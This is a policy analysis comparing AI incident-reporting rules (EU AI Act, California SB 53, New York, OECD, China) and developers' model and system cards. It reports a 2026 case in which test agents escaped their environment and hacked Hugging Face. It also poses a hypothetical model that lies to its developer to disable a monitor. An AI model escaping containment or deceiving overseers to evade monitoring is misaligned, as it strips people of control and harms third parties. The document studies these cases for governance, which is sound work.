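Records can share a numbering system and still lack information that users need. For years many users relied on NIST's National Vulnerability Database to add severity scores and standard product names to CVE entries. In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced this work, and thousands of entries accumulated without these additions. Flaws still received CVE numbers, but companies had less information for deciding which to fix first.

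The US government provided nearly all of CVE's funding. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Meanwhile, some board members had announced a foundation to take over the programme, and a computer emergency centre in Luxembourg proposed a system in which several bodies could assign numbers independently. On 13 May the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database.

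The EU ordered the European database in a directive of December 2022, before the scare, so it wasn't created in response. Its design doesn't point to a split either, because it gives flaws European numbers but shows the CVE number beside them where there is one. ENISA is also a member of the CVE programme and assigns CVE numbers itself.

The European system is only a partial backup. If CVE had stopped in April 2025, European users would still have had the old records and could have kept numbering new flaws. But tools elsewhere would not have recognised those numbers until their makers added them, and other bodies might have numbered the same flaws differently. A real split would begin when many new flaws had a European number or an American one and nobody kept a table linking the two.

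China has separated further, more in its reporting rules than in its numbering. Its national vulnerability databases use their own identifiers, but many entries also give the CVE number. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in their products within 48 hours of learning of it. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report, within 24 hours, flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Countries can therefore use the same number for a flaw but have different rules about who must be told and when.

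### Were words or files harder to share?

The table separates the file format from three kinds of agreement about meaning. The entries are judgements about how far countries agree.

| Field | File format | Names of events and things | Severity | Reporting trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Shared, with regional fields and slow upgrades | Shared through MedDRA | Shared list of outcomes, such as death or a hospital stay | Partly national |
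| Aviation | Shared within the EU | Shared through ADREP | Common EU risk scale since 2023 | Shared for accidents and serious incidents |
| Finance | Common core, adopted in part | Mostly shared, except types of institution | Common scale that depends on each firm's response | National |
| Software flaws | Shared | Shared numbers | Common scoring method that needs judgement | National or regional |

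Whether terms or file formats were harder to standardize varied from case to case. People agreed on file formats fairly quickly, but took many years to replace them once companies had built software around them. Shared terms have spread more widely than a pessimist would expect. MedDRA in medicine and ADREP in aviation both reached many countries, helped by permanent staff who revise them and by reporting duties that already existed.

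Terms that carry a judgement or a legal consequence have proved hard to share. "Nausea" means much the same in Tokyo as in London, and an official loses nothing by accepting someone else's code for it, but "high severity" depends on who is judging. Medicine partly avoids this problem by tying "serious" to outcomes anyone can check. AI incident forms could do the same by having people report whether an agent entered a system outside its task, or how long staff lost control of it, before rating the event's severity.

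The reporting trigger is harder still, because companies act on its exact wording. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that excused companies from disclosing a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A common form would have made no difference to these companies, because the law didn't require them to report.

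AI has no equivalent of MedDRA yet. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025, although the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has been working on a common framework. Aviation's shared trigger for reporting is the encouraging precedent, but it rests on a treaty that governments signed in 1944, before most of them had built their own reporting systems, whereas the first legal triggers for reporting AI incidents are already in force.

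## Incident reporting rules compared field by field

Two legal duties to report incidents involving the most capable AI models were in force at the end of 2026. The European Union's applies to general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and California's to "frontier" models. New York and Illinois will add theirs on 1 January 2027. The OECD and three US agencies have published voluntary rules, and China has binding rules on online content and network security that cover some AI incidents. These texts show what companies have to report, but not whether they comply.

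The EU's AI Act also requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice with a draft form attached, gave August 2026 as the starting date. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Providers will therefore probably file no reports under Article 73 before the end of 2027. The separate duty for general-purpose models, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025.

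### What counts as an incident

| Rule | Trigger | Near misses | Who files | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm of four kinds, or a plausible risk of it | Yes, as "hazards" | Anyone | Voluntary |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm of four kinds | No | Provider | Binding, but postponed |
| EU, general-purpose models | The same, and a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Only as background to a serious incident | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Binding, with a voluntary code |
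| California, SB 53 | Four listed events, three of which require harm | Only some cases of deception by a model | Frontier developer; the public may also file | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Binding from January 2027 |
| US agencies' key practices | Uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise controls | Yes | Organisations that train or test agents | Voluntary |
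| China | Unlawful content, or a serious network incident | No | Service provider or network operator | Binding |

The OECD has the broadest definition based on harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

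- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to any of these is an "AI hazard".

The EU's definition of a "serious incident" has nearly the same four parts as the OECD's definition of an incident, but the threshold for most of them is higher. For instance, harm to health must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). If an AI scheduling error stopped a city's trams for an hour, that would be an incident for the OECD but not a serious incident for the EU. Almost any EU serious incident would also be an OECD incident, so European reports could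 go into an OECD database without reclassification.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lists four "critical safety incidents" instead:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or changes or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
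4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, crimes that a model commits autonomously, or loss of control. Amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

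The European and Californian definitions each cover incidents that the other doesn't. Suppose a model's error permanently disables part of a power grid and does $200 million of damage, but hurts nobody. The provider would have to report this to the EU within two days but wouldn't have to report it to California. Now suppose Alder 3, the invented model from the first section, lies to its developer's staff during ordinary internal use to switch off a monitor, and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California would require a report, but the EU's definition wouldn't cover the deception unless it led to serious harm. Software that converts reports between formats couldn't fill these gaps, because it can't convert a report that nobody was required to file.

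The laws also cover different models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under only the European rules.

Under the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, an event can be a "control incident" without causing outside harm. The guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. One that makes unauthorised payments from its operator's own account, or moves a robot arm without permission, may cause only a control incident.

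Chinese reporting rules focus on unlawful content and cybersecurity incidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a November 2025 paper, begins its review of Chinese regulation with the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the country's internet regulator issued in 2023. These require a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Separate measures, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Neither set of measures has a category for a model that escapes its developer's control. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network, the company would have to report the attack, but its report might not identify the agent's developer.

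Countries that define an incident identically could still count incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments. If a flaw in one model injures one customer at each of 40 companies, one authority could record a single incident and another could record 40.

### Deadlines, follow-up and secrecy

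| Rule | Deadline | Required contents | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | None | 7 of 29 criteria | OECD monitor or a national authority | The monitor is public |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Draft form in five sections | National authority | Confidential, with exceptions |
| EU, general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates | Nine items | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential, with exceptions |
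| California | 15 days | Four items | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary |
| New York | 72 hours | The same four items | State office | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| US agencies' key practices | None binding | None binding | Affected parties and government | Encouraged |
| China | "Prompt" for content; 1 to 4 hours for most network operators | Varies | Competent authorities | No public summary required |

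California and New York also require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The warning goes to an appropriate body, such as the police, which may be in a different jurisdiction from the office that receives the full report.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires reporting only "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, lists them by type of harm. A provider has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other types of harm.

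If a developer learned at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that an agent outside its control had caused a death, and that the danger had passed, its reports would be due to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, to the EU by 11 March and to California by 16 March. The company would therefore write its first account for New York, when it had had the least time to find out what happened. California counts the time from discovery, while New York counts it from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

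Under the Code, the provider follows its first report with an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If resolving the incident takes ten weeks from the first report, the AI Office receives four documents. A Californian developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report", according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, but doesn't have to. A researcher who compared the latest record from each place would often be comparing a final European report with an initial Californian one. To avoid this, authorities would need a field for the status of each report, and act legal argues that the EU's template should have had one.

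The rules on passing reports to other governments matter as much as the forms. California's law lets officials send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it lists no foreign authority. New York's text, as IRMI reproduces it, refers to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. The AI Act allows the Commission and EU members to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement. The Commission could therefore send a report to a foreign partner more easily than California could, whatever format either used. A developer can always send its own report to both, and most records may be shared between the EU and the US this way.

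### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by the research organisation GovAI.

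California's answer is understandable given the wording of its law. The clauses on model weights and loss of control apply only if someone is hurt, and nobody appears to have been, although "loss of control" is a fair description of what happened. The catastrophic-risk clause requires harm on a scale that a hack of one company is unlikely to cause. Agents that leave a test environment have plainly bypassed some of their developer's controls, but the deception clause requires both that they deceive the developer and that there is evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. A more expansive reading might have covered the breach if the agents had hidden their actions from OpenAI's staff.

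OpenAI's notification doesn't establish that European rules required one. A break-in meets the Act's definition only if it causes one of the four kinds of serious harm, such as serious harm to property. But the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and its commitments cover a model's whole life, including the period before release. OpenAI may have concluded that it had to report, or it may have reported as a precaution, since the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Even without the postponement, Article 73 would have applied only if the agents had been part of a high-risk system.

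Under the OECD framework, the breach was an incident if it harmed property or broke laws that protect people's rights, and a hazard otherwise. Either would be reportable, and Hugging Face could have filed the report itself. Under the October guidance, which fits the event best, the breach was a control incident if nobody had instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face, because they took significant uninstructed actions that compromised the limits of their task. For Hugging Face, it was a cybersecurity incident. The two companies could have sent US agencies correct reports about the same event under different definitions, and an official would have needed a shared identifier to match them.

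New York's law was not yet in force, but it would have led to the same result as California's because it uses the same definition. The result under Illinois's law would probably have been the same. In China, a company in Hugging Face's position would have had to report as the network operator if the attack was serious enough.

The laws differed on whether a report was required. Even if California and the EU had already adopted one schema, the EU would still have received a notification, and California law would still not have required a report.

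### Which fields match

The OECD tried to create a common form before countries settled their own rules. Perset and colleagues warned that aligning reporting systems after countries had built them would be costly and inefficient. The expert group behind the framework had four co-chairs, including officials from the European Commission and two US bodies, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute.

The OECD's staff began with 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources, and added 19 that supplied information the ten did not cover. Of the resulting 29, seven are mandatory:

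- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the person filing
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The OECD framework makes the date, the country and the name of the AI system optional. This probably suits a form that anyone may fill in, since a bystander may not know which model was involved. But two authorities could exchange records that were complete under the OECD's rules and still be unable to tell whether the records described the same event. The framework lets an authority make more criteria mandatory.

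The EU's form for general-purpose models dates from 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the nine items in the Code, of which the first seven belong in the initial report. The root cause analysis and any related patterns, including data on near misses, can come later. The California and New York rules list only four items, in almost identical words.

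| Information | OECD framework | EU, general-purpose models | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Optional | Start and end dates | Required |
| What happened | Required | Chain of events | "Short and plain statement" |
| Which model | Optional | Required | No separate field |
| Harm | Type required, amount optional | Harm and victims | No separate field |
| The AI system's role | Required, from a list | Root cause analysis | No separate field |
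| Severity | Required, on a scale | No separate item | No separate field |
| Evidence | Required | Description of what is available | No separate field |
| Response | Optional | Taken or planned | No separate field |
| Why the event meets the legal definition | No field | No separate item | Required |
| Whether the model was in internal use | No field | No separate item | Required |

The only field required in every column is an account of what happened, which is also the hardest to compare by software because it is free text. An official in California who received a final European report could copy the date and shorten the chain of events, but would then have to apply California's definition to the facts and search the text for whether the model was in internal use. A European official with a Californian report would have a date and a short statement, and would have to ask the developer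 for nearly everything else.

The developer usually still has the missing facts on file. Signatories of the EU Code must keep their documentation for at least five years, so a second authority with the power to request the details could often get them if it asked in time.

Severity ratings would convert badly in either direction. The OECD's options run from "hazard" through "serious hazard", "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster". The EU's nine items include no such rating, although a report's level of detail must match the incident's severity. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set their own severity scores and list a common approach as future work. Until a common approach exists, scores could differ between companies, as they can under FIRE.

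California could fill most of its gaps without changing its law. SB 53 requires a reporting mechanism "that includes all of the following" four items, which appears to set a minimum. If so, the Office of Emergency Services could add a field for the model's name or adopt the OECD's list of harms, but it could not widen the definition of a critical safety incident this way. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's early choices, including how officials sort information about incidents, to shape its approach for years.

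### Proposals to widen the triggers

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, criticises both the American state laws and the EU regime. It recommends that they cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. After an incident, developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix the failure, and authorities would require independent investigations of the most serious cases. Regulators would also test "safe harbours" that protect companies which report early and candidly. The brief also calls for more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, so that a company under attack could find out whose agent was responsible.

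The Hugging Face case supports the first of these recommendations well. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, didn't require a report on one of the year's best-known AI failures because its rule required an injury. The case gives less support for changing the EU's reporting trigger, since the EU did receive a notification. GovAI's complaint about the EU regime is that it doesn't require an independent outside investigation after a report, or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

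Near misses would also be hard to define in reporting rules. Developers' monitors raise many alerts, most of which reveal no problem, and each company would have to decide which ones posed a foreseeable risk. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, though other dangerous industries have such systems. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company with poor monitoring would discover fewer near misses and file fewer reports, so it could appear safer than companies with better monitoring.

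In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his broader earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. An amendment looks plausible, since both OpenAI and the law's author favour change. It would make Californian reports more useful, but unless and until the EU and the other states made similar changes, it would also increase the differences between their reports and California's.

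### Signs of convergence

American states have already converged. New York's legislature first tied the reporting duty in its RAISE Act to much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, adopted California's definition. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls this a "Sacramento Effect". Illinois followed in July with a law that uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

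This fits the economics of standards, since neither New York nor Illinois had an established reporting format to give up. Both still chose a shorter deadline than California's. Illinois gives developers 72 hours, like New York, and according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), reports go to the state's attorney general as well as its emergency agency. A developer could write one report within three days and send it to all three states, so these differences add little work.

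The states' rules may diverge later. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates the final amendment, describes New York's regulators as able to make rules directly, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions. New York could then refine what counts as an incident within months, while California would need a new statute.

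SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. The federal rule doesn't have to require any report to California, so the state could end up with no record of its own. New York has the same clause but requires developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it.

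These clauses could turn voluntary guidance into a legal duty. If California designated a federal guidance document, any developer that opted in would break state law by failing to meet the document's standards. California could conceivably designate the October guidance on control incidents, because the clause covers guidance documents as well as laws. The state would first have to decide that the guidance's reporting practices were as strict as its own, which is doubtful because the guidance has no binding deadline. A later version might qualify. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists incident information sharing and an update of the agency's general incident response guidelines as future work.

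Neither clause lets a developer comply by filing a report with a foreign government. A developer that sends the EU's AI Office a full report of a critical safety incident within two days must still file a separate one with California. California's legislature could change this by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services designate foreign rules too, without changing the state's definition of an incident or its reporting form. One report could then meet both governments' requirements even though their formats differ, but California would need a right to a copy, as New York has for federal reports.

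The EU already avoids some duplicate reporting within its own law. Banks and other financial firms must report major computer incidents under a separate regulation with standard templates. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, for AI systems in financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights would require a further report under the AI Act. A discriminatory loan decision would need an AI Act report, but a software failure that stops payments would not.

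The EU and the OECD have converged more on definitions than on forms. The Commission seeks alignment with the OECD framework, and the two definitions share a structure. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, about six months after the OECD published its framework, but adopted neither the OECD's definition nor most of its mandatory fields. The lack of a common text therefore can't explain the difference.

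### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments don't host a company that trains the largest models. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the laws, guidance and strategies of nineteen such countries and the EU. They coded provisions in four areas, including serious incident reporting, and also recorded where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these governments are adopting similar kinds of provisions but differ in how binding they make them.

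The figures describe texts as of 30 July 2026 and come from a working paper whose dataset is still under revision. The sample leaves out the United States and China, and the 22% covers all four areas rather than incident reporting alone. Even so, the figures suggest that countries can agree much more on vocabulary than on duties.

Most existing reporting duties use channels that governments built for other purposes. They apply more often to companies that use AI, such as supervised firms and online platforms, than to model developers. If a foreign model caused a failure that stopped payments at a bank, the bank might report it to its financial regulator on an ordinary operational-incident form. The regulator would learn that payments had stopped, but perhaps not which model was involved or whether the same fault had appeared elsewhere.

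Some of these countries may copy the EU, though companies have less reason to spread European reporting practice than they had with data protection. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that a company could sell the same trained model everywhere and supply full documentation only where the law requires it. Privacy law had forced companies to rebuild their data systems, and running a second, weaker system then saved them little. They also cite Iradukunda's reply that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so signatories will tend to follow them worldwide. Both could be right, because safeguards built into a model stay in place wherever it is sold, while a company can still send its incident reports only to the EU.

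## Model cards and developers' safety reports

Most incident reports are confidential, but developers publish much of what they write about their own models. An official in Nairobi can download a new model's system card the day it appears, but may be unable to compare it with a competing model's card because each developer largely decides what to include.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), the card covered a model's intended uses, which would help a buyer decide whether the model suited a particular job. The card would also break down test results by group, because a face-recognition model that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on older women. It would describe the test data so that readers could judge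 whether the tests resembled their own circumstances.

This design suits a model with a single use, but a general-purpose model has many, and its developer may worry as much about cyberattacks as about uneven accuracy. The leading laboratories now publish system cards that can run to hundreds of pages, and they sometimes split the information about a model between documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, for example, lists addenda to the cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, so a reader may have to combine two documents to learn what applies to the current version.

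### What developers now have to write

| Document | Subject | Who can read it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | One general-purpose model | Authorities on request; companies that build on the model get part of it | Set fields with short answers |
| EU Safety and Security Model Report | One model with systemic risk | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Free text on prescribed topics |
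| California transparency report | One frontier model | Everyone, though the developer may redact parts | Free text covering listed items |
| Hiroshima report | A whole organisation | Everyone | Tick boxes and free text |
| System card | One model or a few related ones | Everyone | Free text |

The form is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The information it covers includes the model's size, the origin of its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The AI Act makes documentation compulsory, but developers don't have to use this form, because signing the Code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

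The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to the European Commission. These companies must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and how they tested for them. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which officials can read to see what a score means in practice. Developers publish a summary of the report only if doing so is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

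California's SB 53 requires less detail but more public disclosure. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law hardly sets a format of its own, since it lets developers put this information in a larger document and names system cards as an example.

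### One system card set against each request

In November 2026 Anthropic published a joint system card for two versions of its latest model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card section by section. The card starts with a summary of the model's training, then covers tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary policy on severe risks. Later sections cover cybersecurity, safeguards and the safety of agents. The card also includes an assessment of the model's welfare and a report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluator.

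The table judges, from the card's structure and the wording of each request, how much Anthropic could reuse.

| Request | Usable unchanged | Needs rewriting | Has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | Risk tests, their results and METR's part | Little, since a summary is enough | Perhaps small items, such as a list of languages |
| EU Model Report | Results on biological threats and cybersecurity | Changes in alignment risk; tests on influence campaigns | Random samples of outputs; details of security |
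| EU Model Documentation Form | Very little | The training summary | Model size, computing power and energy, which the company doesn't normally publish |
| Hiroshima report | Individual test results, as examples | Descriptions of safeguards, as company-wide practice | Organisational governance and research spending |

The Mythos 5.2 model card and the EU Code cover largely the same subjects. The Code requires every Model Report to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The card has material on all four, but its tests of whether the model would help with malicious influence campaigns cover only part of what the Code means by manipulation.

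The section on alignment, which covers whether the model acts as its developer intends, would be the hardest to reuse. Mowshowitz describes it as a "delta", an update on changes since an earlier assessment. An official with only this card would learn whether the risk had risen, but might not learn how high it was before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, likewise refers to a separate risk report. A foreign authority that wants a complete record therefore has to collect several documents and check that their dates match.

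### What companies file under the Hiroshima framework

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and asked the OECD to run a voluntary reporting framework, which opened in February 2025. The framework is the closest thing to a common international format for developers' safety reports. On 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, about 16 of which filed in both years. The filers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as a Korean school and the company that runs the Paris metro, but no Chinese organisations.

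The first version of the HAIP reporting framework had 39 mostly open-ended questions and no prescribed length. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people in the AI community and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight answered as developers, six answered as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use), and the rest took some other approach. Comparing answers to the same question would often mean comparing one company's general policy with another's treatment of a single product.

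Report length is a poor guide to what companies disclosed. Microsoft's report ran to 60 pages, OpenAI's to 30 and Anthropic's to 10, according to Bogen and colleagues' appendix. But about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents, and some used links in place of an answer. A company can change its report by editing a linked page, without filing a new one.

Companies were also writing for different readers. Interviews published by the OECD with 11 of the first 19 organisations to file identified five audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. Some participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring or ranking the reports. A company can gain a reputation for openness by taking part, but it may lose some of that reputation if readers can easily see that a competitor does more. Developers may therefore welcome a shared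 framework but resist the parts that would let readers compare companies.

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that it separates the questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and that several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, which makes answers easier to count. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations that filed between June and September build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 have specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessing the tools, data and connected systems along with the model.

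In the new version, the OECD still doesn't ask organisations which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk, as *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out. This is a large gap, because a company could tick "red-teaming", the practice of attacking one's own system to find weaknesses, without revealing whether its testers looked for help with bioweapons or for rude replies. *Unmitigated?* looked at what the world's 100 largest companies say publicly and found that 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks but rarely tied a measure to a particular risk.

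The OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to file under the new version, but fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not filed. Some reports may be late, since the OECD will include any that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

### What the cards leave out

Ordinary model cards cover technical matters fairly completely but limits much less so. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 cards from Hugging Face on a three-level scale, from absent to detailed, for each topic. Over 90% of the cards gave the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or understanding why the model gives a particular answer. Most models on Hugging Face don't come from frontier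 laboratories, so these figures don't apply directly to the long system cards that the institutes care about most.

Findings in this kind of research depend heavily on which cards are sampled. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), which compares model cards with ethics guidelines, used five cards picked at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five more from the 30 models then trending on the site. Ten cards chosen this way can show what careful documentation looks like, but not how common it is.

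*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the software around it, such as access controls, isolation and logging. Few developers update their cards with failures that occur after release. After the Hugging Face breach, a foreign official would have wanted to know how OpenAI isolated its test environment, but a card that covers only the model would not include this.

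Readers often can't compare two model cards even when both contain test results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers scattered results into one record and flags missing information. Its designers reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 10 people to decide on the fields, then applied the tool to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. Those results cover less than 3% of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, so two models picked at random may have few tests in common, or none.

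Governments have done little to fix this. *Audit Cards* (2025) checked whether 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and developers' own policies, require or recommend reporting particular facts about an evaluation. Only eight covered matters essential to the integrity of the process, and only two covered the access and resources that evaluators received. Reports can therefore look the same whether outside evaluators had two days with a restricted version of a model or two months with the full version. The study used the third draft of the EU Code, so it may understate what the final text requires.

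### A complete card can still be wrong

All these studies measure what developers wrote, not whether it was true. If a hypothetical model card gives a refusal rate of 97%, a researcher scoring completeness will mark refusals as covered, even if the testers used only easy requests or someone typed the wrong number.

Model cards can contain errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and two days later the company published a list of corrections. Some figures had been labelled Mythos instead of Fable, and the card had given the wrong setting for the model's best result on one benchmark. A checklist would have given both versions the same score. Anthropic deserves credit for listing the changes, but an authority that had saved the card on 9 June would still have a copy with the errors.

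The Hiroshima reports also get little outside checking. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they don't verify the substance. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations in the first round didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and rarely gave figures such as error rates.

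The laws put some pressure on developers to be truthful. California forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the European Commission can fine a provider that gives it incorrect information. But officials would still have to discover the error, usually by running their own tests or obtaining the developer's logs.

### Will one document serve everywhere?

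A handful of developers supply most of the world with frontier models, and it is easiest for each to write one model card or safety report and send it to everyone, which could produce a common format without any treaty. But as Christoph argues, paperwork is easy to vary from country to country, so different legal duties could lead developers to write different versions for different countries.

The evidence so far suggests that developers will reuse the same published documents across jurisdictions. California accepts a system card, and New York and Illinois have modelled their laws on California's. Few other governments require anything different. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 refers to both its voluntary policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework it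 wrote to comply with California's law, so one document already serves both purposes.

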